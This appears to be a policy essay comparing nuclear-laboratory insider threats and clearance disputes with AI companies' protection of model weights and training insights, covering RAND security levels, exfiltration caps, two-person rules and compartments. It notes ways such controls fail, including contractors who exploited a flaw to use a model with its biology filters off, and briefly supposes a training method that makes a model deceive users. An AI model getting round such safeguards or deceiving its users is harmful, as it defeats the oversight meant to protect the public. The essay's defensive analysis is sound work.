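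The warning about background checks also applies to AI companies that use outside firms. A company that gives a cloud supplier's engineers or a contractor's staff access to its systems usually relies on the other firm's checks, just as the Americans relied on Britain's clearance of Fuchs. A respected researcher who recommends a former student to an AI company plays a role like Peierls's. Most such recommendations are honest and accurate, as Peierls's probably was, but they are evidence of ability, and people who admire someone's work tend to trust that person in other ways too.

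Colleagues often see signs of trouble and say nothing. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the offenders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and 92% acted after a setback such as a demotion or dismissal. The figures suggest that warning signs often exist before an attack, but they cover only people who went on to commit sabotage, so they don't show that a worried colleague or a demotion is a good predictor. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, Army officers who knew of his violent views gave him good reviews and let him transfer to another base. An AI company that quietly lets a suspected engineer resign likewise passes him to a competitor.

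Managers do not always listen when staff raise security concerns. Former OpenAI employees have said that colleagues did so for years before someone hid a recorder in a conference room. Rudman described almost the opposite culture at the weapons laboratories, where scientists resisted the people trying to protect their work.

Too many false alarms can make a monitoring system useless. In 2012 three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, the Tennessee plant that stores weapons uranium, and reached the wall of the storage building. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped checking its alarms. A company's analysts could likewise start ignoring alerts if their software flagged hundreds of innocent engineers.

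Insiders also learn how the defences work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. An AI company's internal investigators could do the same, so somebody else needs to review their searches. Security tests also need to be realistic. For years the company that guarded Y-12 told its officers in advance which buildings a mock attack would target, and it collected $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance. Even a rule that two people must act together can fail. The Northern Bank's vault in Belfast would open only if two managers were present, so in 2004 robbers took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million.

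Quintana's reason for taking files home would be familiar at any company with tight deadlines. Bunn and Sagan quote an estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in a large organization are pointless or harmful, and argue that such rules teach staff to ignore the useful ones. An AI researcher who waits two days for permission to read a dataset has a strong reason to keep a private copy of the next one. AI developers can reduce this problem more easily than Los Alamos could, because they write most of their own rules and can drop the ones that don't work.

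Los Alamos's methods for keeping track of secrets transfer less well to AI developers. Its inventories covered physical objects, so a check could reveal that a drive was missing. When an engineer copies a file of model weights, the original stays in place, and an inventory would not reveal the copy. The company therefore has to record and limit copying on systems where staff and automated tools legitimately copy files thousands of times a day. An employee may also be able to take algorithmic insights without copying any files.

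The United States identified Fuchs about four years after he gave away the bomb's design, and it learned of Lee's 1985 disclosure after 12 years. Weapons designs stay dangerous for decades, so even a late discovery can help the government judge what an enemy knows. A training method may be out of date within a year or two, and by then the thief's new employer will have had most of the benefit, so AI companies need to detect theft within days or weeks. Overreacting would also harm them more than it harmed the weapons laboratories. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped research for six months over two imaginary disks, it could fall a whole generation of models behind its rivals, so its executives are more likely to repeat the mistake of 2000 than the overreaction of 2004.

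The law also restricts people less after they leave an AI developer than after they leave a weapons laboratory. The government could prosecute Mascheroni 20 years after he left Los Alamos because nuclear weapons information stays secret by law wherever a person works. An AI researcher who joins a competitor, as many do, can lawfully use everything they have learned except trade secrets, and the line between general skill and a trade secret is often unclear.

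People outside the laboratories exposed most of these insiders. Codebreakers found Fuchs and Hall, an informant led the FBI to Seborer, an undercover agent caught Mascheroni, and the police came across Quintana's files by chance. An AI company has no codebreakers or undercover agents, so without a warning from the government, it will have to rely on its own logs and on colleagues willing to report what they see.

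## Access limits that apply to everyone

Security staff at Los Alamos misjudged Klaus Fuchs, and an AI company will eventually misjudge someone too. Access limits reduce the harm from such mistakes because they apply to all staff, loyal or hostile. For example, an engineer without access to the model weights cannot copy them, regardless of his debts or loyalties.

### Few copies and few people

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, said that some researchers at AI companies still kept model weights on their own machines, including laptops. Extra copies make theft easier because a thief needs only the least protected one. RAND (2024) therefore recommends that a company at SL2 keep weights only on servers. At SL3, it recommends that the company keep them in a few central places, prevent staff from making their own copies, and have most people use the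 model through software that does not expose the weights. RAND also suggests a ceiling for each kind of access.

| Kind of access at SL3 | Most people allowed |
|---|---|
| Asking the model questions and seeing only its answers | No ceiling; this can include the public |
| Running any code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out | 100 |
| Working freely with the weights on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave | 50 |
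| Making a full copy of the weights | 20 |

These limits protect against a spy, or a departing employee who steals on the way out, whose job is elsewhere in the company. Suppose again that 5 of a company's 5,000 staff are hostile, and that 50 people may work freely with the weights. If the company chose the 50 without knowing who was loyal, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the five is among them. A foreign intelligence service can improve those odds by recruiting one of the 50, but it first has to identify them.

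Some of RAND's experts said that model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Limits on how many people have access also affect safety work. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, which examines a model's internals to learn how it produces its answers, needs full access to the weights.

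### A cap on how fast data can leave

Frontier models are so large that a company can protect the weights by limiting how fast data can leave the server. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts any code from authorized staff but sends back at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so copying a one-terabyte model would take roughly 285 years.

A thief could manage with less than the full model, for instance by rounding the weights to fewer digits. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the data. Copying a tenth would still take 28 years. RAND also suggests a looser limit that lets up to 50 researchers take out a gigabyte each per month. One researcher would then need about eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but all 50 together, or a hacker who controlled their accounts, could do it in two months.

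The cap works even against an insider with full authorization. It does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, because 400 kilobytes an hour is about 200 pages of plain text. At that rate, Linwei Ding would have needed ten hours to transfer the 2,000 pages he took from Google.

Thiergart and colleagues want the SL5 version of the cap to be physical, at the boundary of isolated "weight enclaves", so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software inside. Staff would move anything larger on encrypted drives. They concede that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, a serious handicap for a company whose chips are spread over several data centres. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about caps at lower security levels. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to it.

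### The two-person rule

The US military has long forbidden anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. In 2013, after Edward Snowden copied huge numbers of secret files while working as a contractor, the National Security Agency announced a similar two-person rule for its system administrators. At SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, would have to approve each full copy of the weights.

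The two-person rule matters most against saboteurs, who may need to change only a few lines of code and do not have to take anything out of the building. If 5 of 5,000 staff are hostile, the chance that two people paired at random are both hostile is less than one in a million. The rule also catches honest mistakes.

The more common weakness is an honest but hurried reviewer who approves a colleague's change after a glance. Engineers also tend to build shortcuts for emergencies, and RAND warns companies to remove any feature that lets one person force a change through. A spy can sometimes choose a friendly reviewer, so it helps if the company assigns reviewers.

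### Groves, Oppenheimer and the colloquium

Compartmentalization is the hardest access limit to apply, and people at Los Alamos argued about it from the start. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". At Oak Ridge, tens of thousands of people worked on enriching uranium, and most learned what the work was for only when they heard about Hiroshima.

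J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought Los Alamos could not work that way. Designing the bomb raised problems in physics, chemistry, metallurgy and explosives at once, and nobody could predict who would have the useful idea. The two men compromised. The Army isolated the site on a mesa in New Mexico, guarded it and censored the mail, and the scientists could talk fairly freely inside the fence. Staff scientists wore white badges that admitted them to a weekly colloquium on the progress of the whole project, which most technicians could not attend.

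The open arrangement probably helped in the summer of 1944, when the laboratory found that plutonium made in reactors would not work in the gun-type bomb it had planned. Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos within weeks around a different design, implosion, and many of the people he moved already knew the problem.

Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described a smaller example of secrecy slowing work in a 1975 talk. The Army had assigned a group of young soldiers to run calculating machines without telling them why. Feynman got permission to explain the purpose. He recalled that the group had solved three problems in the nine months before the explanation and nine in the three months after it. Feynman may have embellished the story, and the group also found better ways to organize the calculations, so secrecy was not the only reason for their earlier slowness.

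The colloquium also helped Fuchs, and Groves later wrote that it was one reason Fuchs's betrayal did so much damage. Groves's rule of strict compartments would have kept Fuchs from some of what he learned in meetings, but Fuchs would still have had access to the laboratory's most valuable secret because he worked on the theory of implosion himself.

### Why ideas are harder to lock up than weights

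AI companies face the same argument over algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider these much harder to contain than weights because researchers need them for their work. The RAND study found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, and experts at its workshop said that a major insight could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

Their main defence is compartmentalization, which they illustrate with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen. She chooses training data and needs to know how her choices affect a secret, cheaper training recipe that another team has developed. What happens next depends on the company's security level for insights:

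- With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it to her laptop.
- At the second level, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary because she does not need the recipe.
- At the third level, each team's work has a code name and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary with the techniques removed, and software logs the transfer.
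- At the fourth level, two people must approve the summary, each team's files have separate encryption keys, and a hidden mark in Chen's copy would identify it if it leaked.
- At the fifth level, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Two people carry the summary on a drive to a handover point.

In the first case, a spy on Chen's team could steal the recipe. At the third level, the spy gets only the summary, and asking many teams for their secrets would leave a suspicious trail. At the fourth level, even a spy planted by a foreign state should reach only one compartment. The defence is weaker against senior people, because someone has to combine the pieces into a model and will know most of the recipes.

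AI tools make it harder to keep compartments separate. For example, an internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may give an engineer in one compartment the details of another. The company therefore has to restrict the assistant's access as carefully as the engineer's.

### Locked-down buildings

For premises that hold weights, RAND's SL3 requires at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints between any public space and the machines. It also calls for hourly patrols and a thorough search for unauthorized devices about once a month. A monthly search on a random day would have had roughly a 7% chance of finding the recorder at OpenAI, which had been in the conference room for only about two days.

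A ban on outside devices would have had a better chance if guards had enforced it at the door. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose one for secure research areas at their fourth level, along with exit searches, soundproof rooms and sensors for hidden radios. At their fifth level, nobody could work on protected insights from home, and the company might house staff on site.

Wartime Los Alamos housed its staff on site, but Klaus Fuchs drove to Santa Fe to meet his Soviet courier. A fence could have stopped him only if guards had searched him on the way out or the Army had never let him leave.

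### What the companies do now

OpenAI calls its compartments "tents". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on a secret model had to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing the model in shared offices. It also reported that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers, used fingerprint scanners at some doors and blocked unapproved internet connections from sensitive systems.

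By November 2026 OpenAI had walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and had put private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to Constantin. It is unclear whether OpenAI made these changes before or after it found the recorder. Staff of Meta's Superintelligence Lab work in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

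These arrangements partly resemble the third of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five levels. They make it harder for a curious or careless colleague, or a spy in another department, to pick up secrets, but they do much less to stop a spy who has authorized access.

Anthropic has published more about its limits. ASL-3 is its set of safeguards for models that could substantially help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorize access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. It designed its security to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees.

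The version of Anthropic's policy from that month excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats ASL-3 was meant to protect against. This broad category covered anyone who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. The policy also excluded insiders working for a state. Under ASL-3, Anthropic therefore promised protection only from employees who could not get such access. The policy did not make clear whether staff at the cloud companies that run Claude counted as insiders. If they did, the exclusion could cover thousands of people.

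Anthropic repeated the exclusion in its February 2026 risk report. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques. The blog rud.is (2026) pointed out that, according to the August report, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

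The same report described a failure involving contractors. Some workers at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and limits on copying them were irrelevant because the contractors wanted only to use the models.

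On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta).

The evidence is second-hand, but it fits Anthropic's admission. It also suggests slow progress, since Thiergart guessed 18 months earlier that most leading companies were already between SL2 and SL3. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, so a company just below it may lack protection from its own staff as well as from foreign states.

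### What the limits cost and what they save

Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems and restricting employees' access, and Mehta notes that this could slow model development. Thiergart wants companies to be ready for SL5, but said in the same 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted broadly agreed that the strictest measures were effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether any particular company's secrets justified them.

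Compartments can also hide dangers from the people who would recognize them. Feynman recalled that Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge during the war and saw workers handling uranium dissolved in water. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and kept each batch below that amount. They did not know that water allows a much smaller quantity to start a chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics, and told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the Army let him explain it. The engineers then redesigned the plant.

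Segrè noticed the danger at Oak Ridge because he was allowed to visit and already knew the physics. An AI company with strict tents could lose that kind of help. Suppose a team finds a training method that makes a model more capable but also more inclined to deceive its users. If only that team can see the method, those best placed to notice the problem have a project that depends on ignoring it. A safety researcher outside the tent might see odd test results but be unable to find out what caused them.

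A company could let a few safety researchers into every compartment, but they would then know more than almost anyone else, which would make them attractive targets for foreign intelligence services. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fifth level would prevent this for the most sensitive compartments by barring their staff from working in any other.

In return, strict limits greatly reduce the number of people a company has to vet and watch. The hypothetical screening test that wrongly flagged about 500 of 5,000 staff would wrongly flag only about five of the 50 with unrestricted access to the weights, few enough for analysts to investigate properly. At $5,000 each, investigations as deep as those for a Top Secret clearance would cost $250,000 for the 50 and $25 million for all 5,000. The other 4,950 employees could keep more of their privacy, because none of them could take the model.

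Limiting access helps much less with algorithmic insights, since hundreds of researchers may need some of them every day. A company can cap how many people have access to its weights, and how fast data leaves its servers, without stopping researchers from talking to one another. Compartmentalizing ideas restricts those conversations, so there is a good case for doing it only for the few insights whose theft would do the most harm.

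## Clearances used against dissenting scientists

A manager can shut a scientist out of a project by limiting his access, without accusing him of anything, and a clearance decision can keep him out of the whole profession. Several people who worked for the weapons laboratories have said that managers or officials used these powers to punish them for their statements. In most of these cases the official reason was partly true, so people still argue about the motive.

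### J. Robert Oppenheimer, 1954

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the scientists' committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the laboratories before DOE existed. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Its members doubted the existing design and objected on moral grounds to a weapon with no upper limit on its power. President Truman ordered the program anyway in January 1950.

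Security officers had known for years that Oppenheimer had been close to communists in the 1930s. In July 1943 General Groves ordered the Army to clear him regardless of what it knew about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". A month later Oppenheimer told security officers a partly false story about a Soviet approach, to protect his friend Haakon Chevalier. The AEC considered this history in 1947 and voted unanimously to give him a Q clearance.

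In December 1953 the AEC told Oppenheimer he could either give up his clearance and advisory role or defend himself before a board, and he chose the board (Jaeggli 2022, *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*). Nearly all the charges concerned his communist associations and the Chevalier story. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and continued to oppose it after Truman's decision to develop it.

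Oppenheimer's hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The board's three members had read his FBI file beforehand, but his lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when the testimony turned to secrets. The FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and sending reports on his talks with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Strauss held a grudge against Oppenheimer for ridiculing his views before a congressional committee in 1949.

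The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing". The AEC's commissioners then voted four to one against him, a day before his consultant's contract was due to expire. The majority said it relied on his associations and his falsehoods, not on his advice about the bomb. At Los Alamos, where much of the hydrogen bomb work took place, 494 staff signed a petition supporting him.

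The AEC did have a case against Oppenheimer, who had lied to security officers. Under today's guideline on personal conduct, an ordinary applicant who did that would probably be denied a clearance. Groves himself testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the stricter rules of 1954. But the AEC had known about the lie for seven years. Besides the rules and the national mood, the main change since 1947 was that Oppenheimer had given unwelcome advice and made powerful enemies.

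On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision to revoke his clearance because the process had been flawed. She affirmed his loyalty but did not rule on whether he should have kept the clearance. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who knew of earlier failed attempts to overturn the decision, called the result "Vacated but not Vindicated" (Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*).

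### Hugh DeWitt and Roy Woodruff at Livermore

In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Two Livermore physicists supported the magazine. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe* that Ray Kidder, a weapon designer, became its star witness. Hugh DeWitt, a theorist who had long criticized the laboratory, gave sworn statements in support of publication. The government dropped its suit that September, after a newspaper printed similar information.

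DeWitt afterwards faced threats of discipline on security grounds, and his supporters believed that the laboratory wanted to punish him for helping the defence. The laboratory had a real security concern, because a physicist with a clearance can confirm a secret by calling a published account accurate. DeWitt kept his job and continued to criticize Livermore in print. Kidder also kept his standing, and in 1987 he wrote a report for Congress on whether the United States needed nuclear tests to keep its weapons reliable.

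As an associate director at Livermore, Roy Woodruff was responsible for the X-ray laser, a device meant to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. President Reagan's missile defence program depended partly on it. Edward Teller, one of Livermore's founders, wrote about it directly to senior officials. In December 1984 he told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile. Nobody had tested that design in a nuclear explosion.

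Woodruff drafted a letter to Nitze that called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send it, and he didn't, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). A year earlier, after Teller told the president's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering, Woodruff had also drafted a letter that Batzel preferred he not send, and he didn't send that one either.

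Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985. He later complained to the University of California, which ran Livermore, that Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and ordered that he get no work that would make him visible. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) quotes a university memo whose author suggested having Woodruff "perfect" the grievance in a way that would make it too bureaucratic to interest the television programme *60 Minutes*.

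Batzel told GAO that everybody knew Teller was an optimist and that the science adviser, a physicist, would not have misread him. He said he objected to Woodruff's letter to Nitze because it discussed budgets, and that he wanted Woodruff to make his points in person. Woodruff did so for about two hours in February 1985. The university's inquiry called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". GAO also found that Woodruff and the laboratory's other official representatives had made many statements similar to Teller's, and that Livermore's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate.

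GAO's report on the X-ray laser, which never became a weapon, is disputed. In *UC Berkeley*, a critical essay, Hardman (2016) writes that five of the eight scientists GAO interviewed felt misrepresented. The Scientist (1989) reported that a congressman demanded a retraction and GAO refused.

Woodruff lost influence but kept his access to secrets, since his new unit analyzed intelligence on foreign weapons. The government objected mainly to his going public. The Energy Secretary, John Herrington, told reporters at Livermore, "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab" (Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*). Woodruff had already tried that, but the director had stopped his letters from leaving the lab.

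### Shawn Carpenter at Sandia

Carpenter, a network security analyst, investigated break-ins into Sandia's computers and then, in his own time, traced the hackers to machines in southern China. The same group had stolen files from defence contractors and military sites. His managers wanted him to work only on Sandia's networks. He took his findings to Army investigators and then to the FBI, and worked with them for months.

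Sandia dismissed Carpenter in January 2005, and he lost his Q clearance. The laboratory said he had used confidential information from his job without permission. Carpenter had also broken into other people's computers to trace hackers. He sued for wrongful dismissal in a New Mexico state court, and in February 2007 the jury awarded him more than $4 million, most of it in punitive damages.

Carpenter disagreed with his managers about who was entitled to a warning, and a jury sided with him. He had not criticized nuclear policy or called anything unsafe.

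### James Doyle at Los Alamos

James Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos for about 16 years when the journal *Survival* published his article "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons" in February 2013. He wrote it in his own time and submitted it for review, though laboratory rules did not require him to, and the classification office cleared it for release. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organization, reported that managers had read a draft and that one had told Doyle to balance his views with arguments in favour of nuclear weapons.

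Days after publication, following complaints from a weapons program scientist and a staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, security staff told Doyle that the article contained classified information. At a meeting on 7 February, three trained classifiers and Doyle judged the article unclassified, but Daniel Gerth, the chief classification officer, overruled them. The laboratory did not try to withdraw the article. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that the disputed passage was most likely a remark about Israel's nuclear weapons, which the US government does not officially acknowledge.

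Doyle had worked on drafts at home, so the laboratory ordered him to bring in his family's computer for cleaning. He refused until officials told him he would lose a day's pay for each day he did not comply. The laboratory suspended his Q clearance for a month for refusing. It also stopped his work travel and withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programs.

Some evidence supports the laboratory's side. *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2014) records that DOE's classification office and the State Department both agreed with Gerth. An internal review in September 2013 found that both Doyle and Gerth's side had acted in good faith, and it saw no evidence that anyone had infringed Doyle's intellectual freedom. Doyle's superior, Scott Gibbs, said that withdrawing Doyle's intelligence access was routine because his project did not need it.

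Doyle filed a retaliation complaint, which DOE rejected. On appeal, the hearings office held in June 2014 that Doyle had merely disagreed with a classification decision. It found that the whistleblower rule did not cover a "debatable assertion" that an official had misapplied the guidance, because this was not a report of a substantial violation of law.

Los Alamos dismissed Doyle on 8 July 2014, two weeks after that ruling and one day after the Center for Public Integrity asked the government about his case. The laboratory said it was cutting staff for budget reasons. It had probably planned the layoffs before the Center's inquiry, but the article may still have contributed to his selection. Matthew Bunn of Harvard said that nobody would pursue the article on classification grounds without a political agenda, and former Obama administration officials suspected that Doyle lost his job for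 his views.

The Center for Public Integrity (2014) reported that Frank Klotz, the head of NNSA, had asked DOE's inspector general to investigate the dismissal. In February 2015 the inspector general found serious disorder in the classification office, where managers had dismissed staff complaints as coming from a few malcontents, but that inquiry did not cover whether the office classified too much. In *Doyle Whistleblower Case*, a letter to the Energy Secretary, Doyle (2015) wrote that the promised investigation of his dismissal had never taken place and that the contractor was now asking DOE to throw out his case. By then he worked for Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group critical of the laboratory (Jacobson, 2014, *N.M. Nuke Activist Group Hires Fired LANL Nonproliferation Expert*).

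### Why the individual usually loses

The clearance standard is broad enough to cover almost any dispute. Oppenheimer's board found him loyal and discreet and still had doubts. Los Alamos suspended Doyle's Q clearance over how he reacted to the investigation, not over his opinions or his article. Someone who believes an accusation is false and political is likely to be angry, and security staff can record that anger as a failure to cooperate.

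Secrecy makes it harder for accused scientists to defend themselves. Doyle could not name his own article in public while defending himself, because doing so might have broken his secrecy agreement, and the hearings office left the title out of its ruling. Outside experts who said the article contained no secrets had to guess which sentence the government considered classified. At Oppenheimer's hearing, the board had information about him that his lawyer did not.

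Because clearance rules count any doubt against the individual, an official who wants to remove a critic needs only one real fault, such as an old lie or a file on a home computer, and most long careers contain one. The same fault in a loyal colleague may lead to nothing, but an outsider who sees only the critic's file cannot detect the difference in treatment.

Weapons jobs require a clearance, so an employee who loses one usually loses the job too. The employee can demand a hearing if DOE revokes the clearance, but managers can avoid that process by saying that the employee no longer needs access, a decision that cannot be appealed. Mark Zaid, Doyle's lawyer, called this a retaliatory tool that gives the employee no due process. Under need-to-know rules, however, managers are supposed to withdraw access that an employee no longer needs, so a reviewer would have to prove the manager's motive.

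The courts offer little help to scientists who lose their clearances because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of criminal convictions and past drinking, and he lost his job because every post at the base required one. The Supreme Court ruled, five to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had followed its procedures, and whether Egan could have transferred to other work.

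The court reasoned that the agencies that hold secrets should predict who might betray them, because judges and outside boards lack the expertise. That is a sensible reason not to let a judge overrule a finding about an employee's drinking. But lower courts have since applied *Egan* to many claims of discrimination and retaliation, and expertise in security is little help in deciding whether an official acted out of spite.

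Carpenter avoided this problem by suing his employer over his dismissal instead of asking a court to restore his clearance. AI company staff could also sue their employers over a dismissal today. If the government began to vet them itself, as the SL5 Task Force has proposed, an engineer who believed officials had rejected her for criticizing them would face *Egan*'s limits on challenging clearance decisions.

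### Protections added since

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19) in October 2012. It forbids officials to use a clearance decision as a reprisal for a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report, made through an approved channel, of a breach of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress wrote a similar ban into law in 2014 but ruled out court review.

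DOE's clearance rules now forbid officials to use the procedures to "coerce, restrain, threaten, intimidate, or retaliate" against people for exercising their legal rights, and officials who do so face discipline, according to eCFR. When DOE suspends a clearance, it must tell the holder that he can ask the inspector general to review whether the suspension was a reprisal. A holder who loses that review can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence under Security Executive Agent Directive 9 (SEAD 9), issued in 2022, or to the intelligence agencies' inspector general. Clearance holders can therefore appeal to somebody outside the agency that accused them, which Oppenheimer could not do.

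A separate rule, Part 708, protects employees of DOE's contractors, including the contractors that run the laboratories, from reprisals by their employer. It also protects employees who refuse dangerous work after asking the contractor to fix the problem. The hearings office investigates, a judge hears the case, and the office's director can review the result. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026).

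The burden of proof favors the employee much more in a Part 708 case than in a clearance case. She has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the reprisal. The contractor must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. But the rule excludes complaints in which the employee improperly revealed classified information while making the disclosure, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

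In 2013 Congress gave contractors' employees another way to complain of retaliation, first as a pilot and later permanently. The inspector general investigates these complaints, and a court can enforce the result. Employees have three years to complain, compared with 90 days under Part 708.

Scientists who simply think their managers are wrong can use DOE's Differing Professional Opinion process, which covers only environment, safety and health. An employee submits a technical disagreement in writing, a panel of experts reviews it, and a senior official must answer. A chemist could use the process to argue that a plutonium process was unsafe, but not that the country should build fewer warheads.

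These rules would have protected some of the five people more than others. The answers below are judgements, except in Doyle's case, where DOE has ruled on part of the question.

| Person | What they did | Would today's rules protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Advised against a weapon | Probably not; advice on policy is not a report of wrongdoing |
| DeWitt | Gave sworn statements against the government | Doubtful, unless the statements revealed a breach of law |
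| Woodruff | Tried to correct claims made to senior officials | Possibly, if he could show gross mismanagement |
| Carpenter | Gave evidence of hacking to the FBI | Possibly; the FBI is a permitted recipient, but outsiders had committed the crime |
| Doyle | Published an opinion and disputed its classification | No, according to the 2014 ruling |

### How often the protections have helped

GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) examined 87 cases that employees filed under Part 708 from 2009 to 2014. In a random sample of 30, 22 employees seemed to have no lawyer, while lawyers wrote the contractor's reply in 26 cases. DOE generally reimburses contractors' legal costs unless they lose, so taxpayers often fund only the contractor's side.

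One employee complained that a contractor was changing classified drawings of nuclear weapons without the required approval. The hearings office dismissed his case because his allegations, even if true, did not amount to a plausible report of wrongdoing. DOE's inspector general later found that the contractor had done what the employee alleged. Other employees lost because they missed the 90-day limit.

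Whistleblowers who won their cases were not guaranteed a remedy. In 1998 a court refused to make DOE enforce its own $300,000 award to a whistleblower, and the judge called DOE's whistleblower rule "a mere milquetoast of a regulation". DOE revised the rule the following year, but GAO found in 2016 that employees still could not compel the department to carry out an order. Over the previous 20 years, DOE had issued two violation notices to contractors for retaliation. Its enforcement office has no power over the contractors that run the three weapons laboratories, because Congress gave that power to the head of NNSA.

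GAO also looked at the offices where employees are supposed to raise concerns. Some were part of the contractor's legal or personnel department, which would defend the company if the employee sued. The manager of one office said that the company's top lawyer had pressed her to change a finding that an employee's safety allegations were true. At one site, DOE's concerns manager sent 40% of the concerns he received back to contractors.

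DOE did not know how safe its contractors' employees felt raising concerns. Some surveys drew replies from only about 5% of employees, which officials attributed partly to worries about anonymity. On a troubled waste-treatment project in Washington state, between 63% and 74% of staff agreed that they could raise concerns without fear, and the contractor drew positive conclusions. DOE's independent reviewers got slightly better answers to a similar question but marked the subject as needing attention.

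DOE has since implemented four of the six recommendations in GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), according to the report's follow-up notes. One of them led to a 2017 rule that lets DOE fine contractors for retaliating against employees who raise nuclear safety concerns. DOE never fully evaluated the 2013 pilot, and it is still working on reliable surveys of whether employees feel free to speak. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals also rewrote Part 708 to modernize it, as described in its *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019).

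Employees sometimes win. In 2017, DOE found that the main contractor at its Savannah River Site had illegally fired an employee for cooperating with a congressional inquiry into retaliation (Leone, *DOE Office Says SRNS Retaliated Against Whistleblower*, 2017). But the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals also lists decisions against many employees, including Sharpe, Tripplet, Williams and Starr. A complaint can also fail before any judge considers it. In December 2025, DOE's local concerns manager at Los Alamos dismissed one for lack of jurisdiction, leaving the employee to appeal (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, *In the Matter of Cara Zosh*, 2026). The 2013 law remains in use, most recently in a decision issued in September (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher*, 2026).

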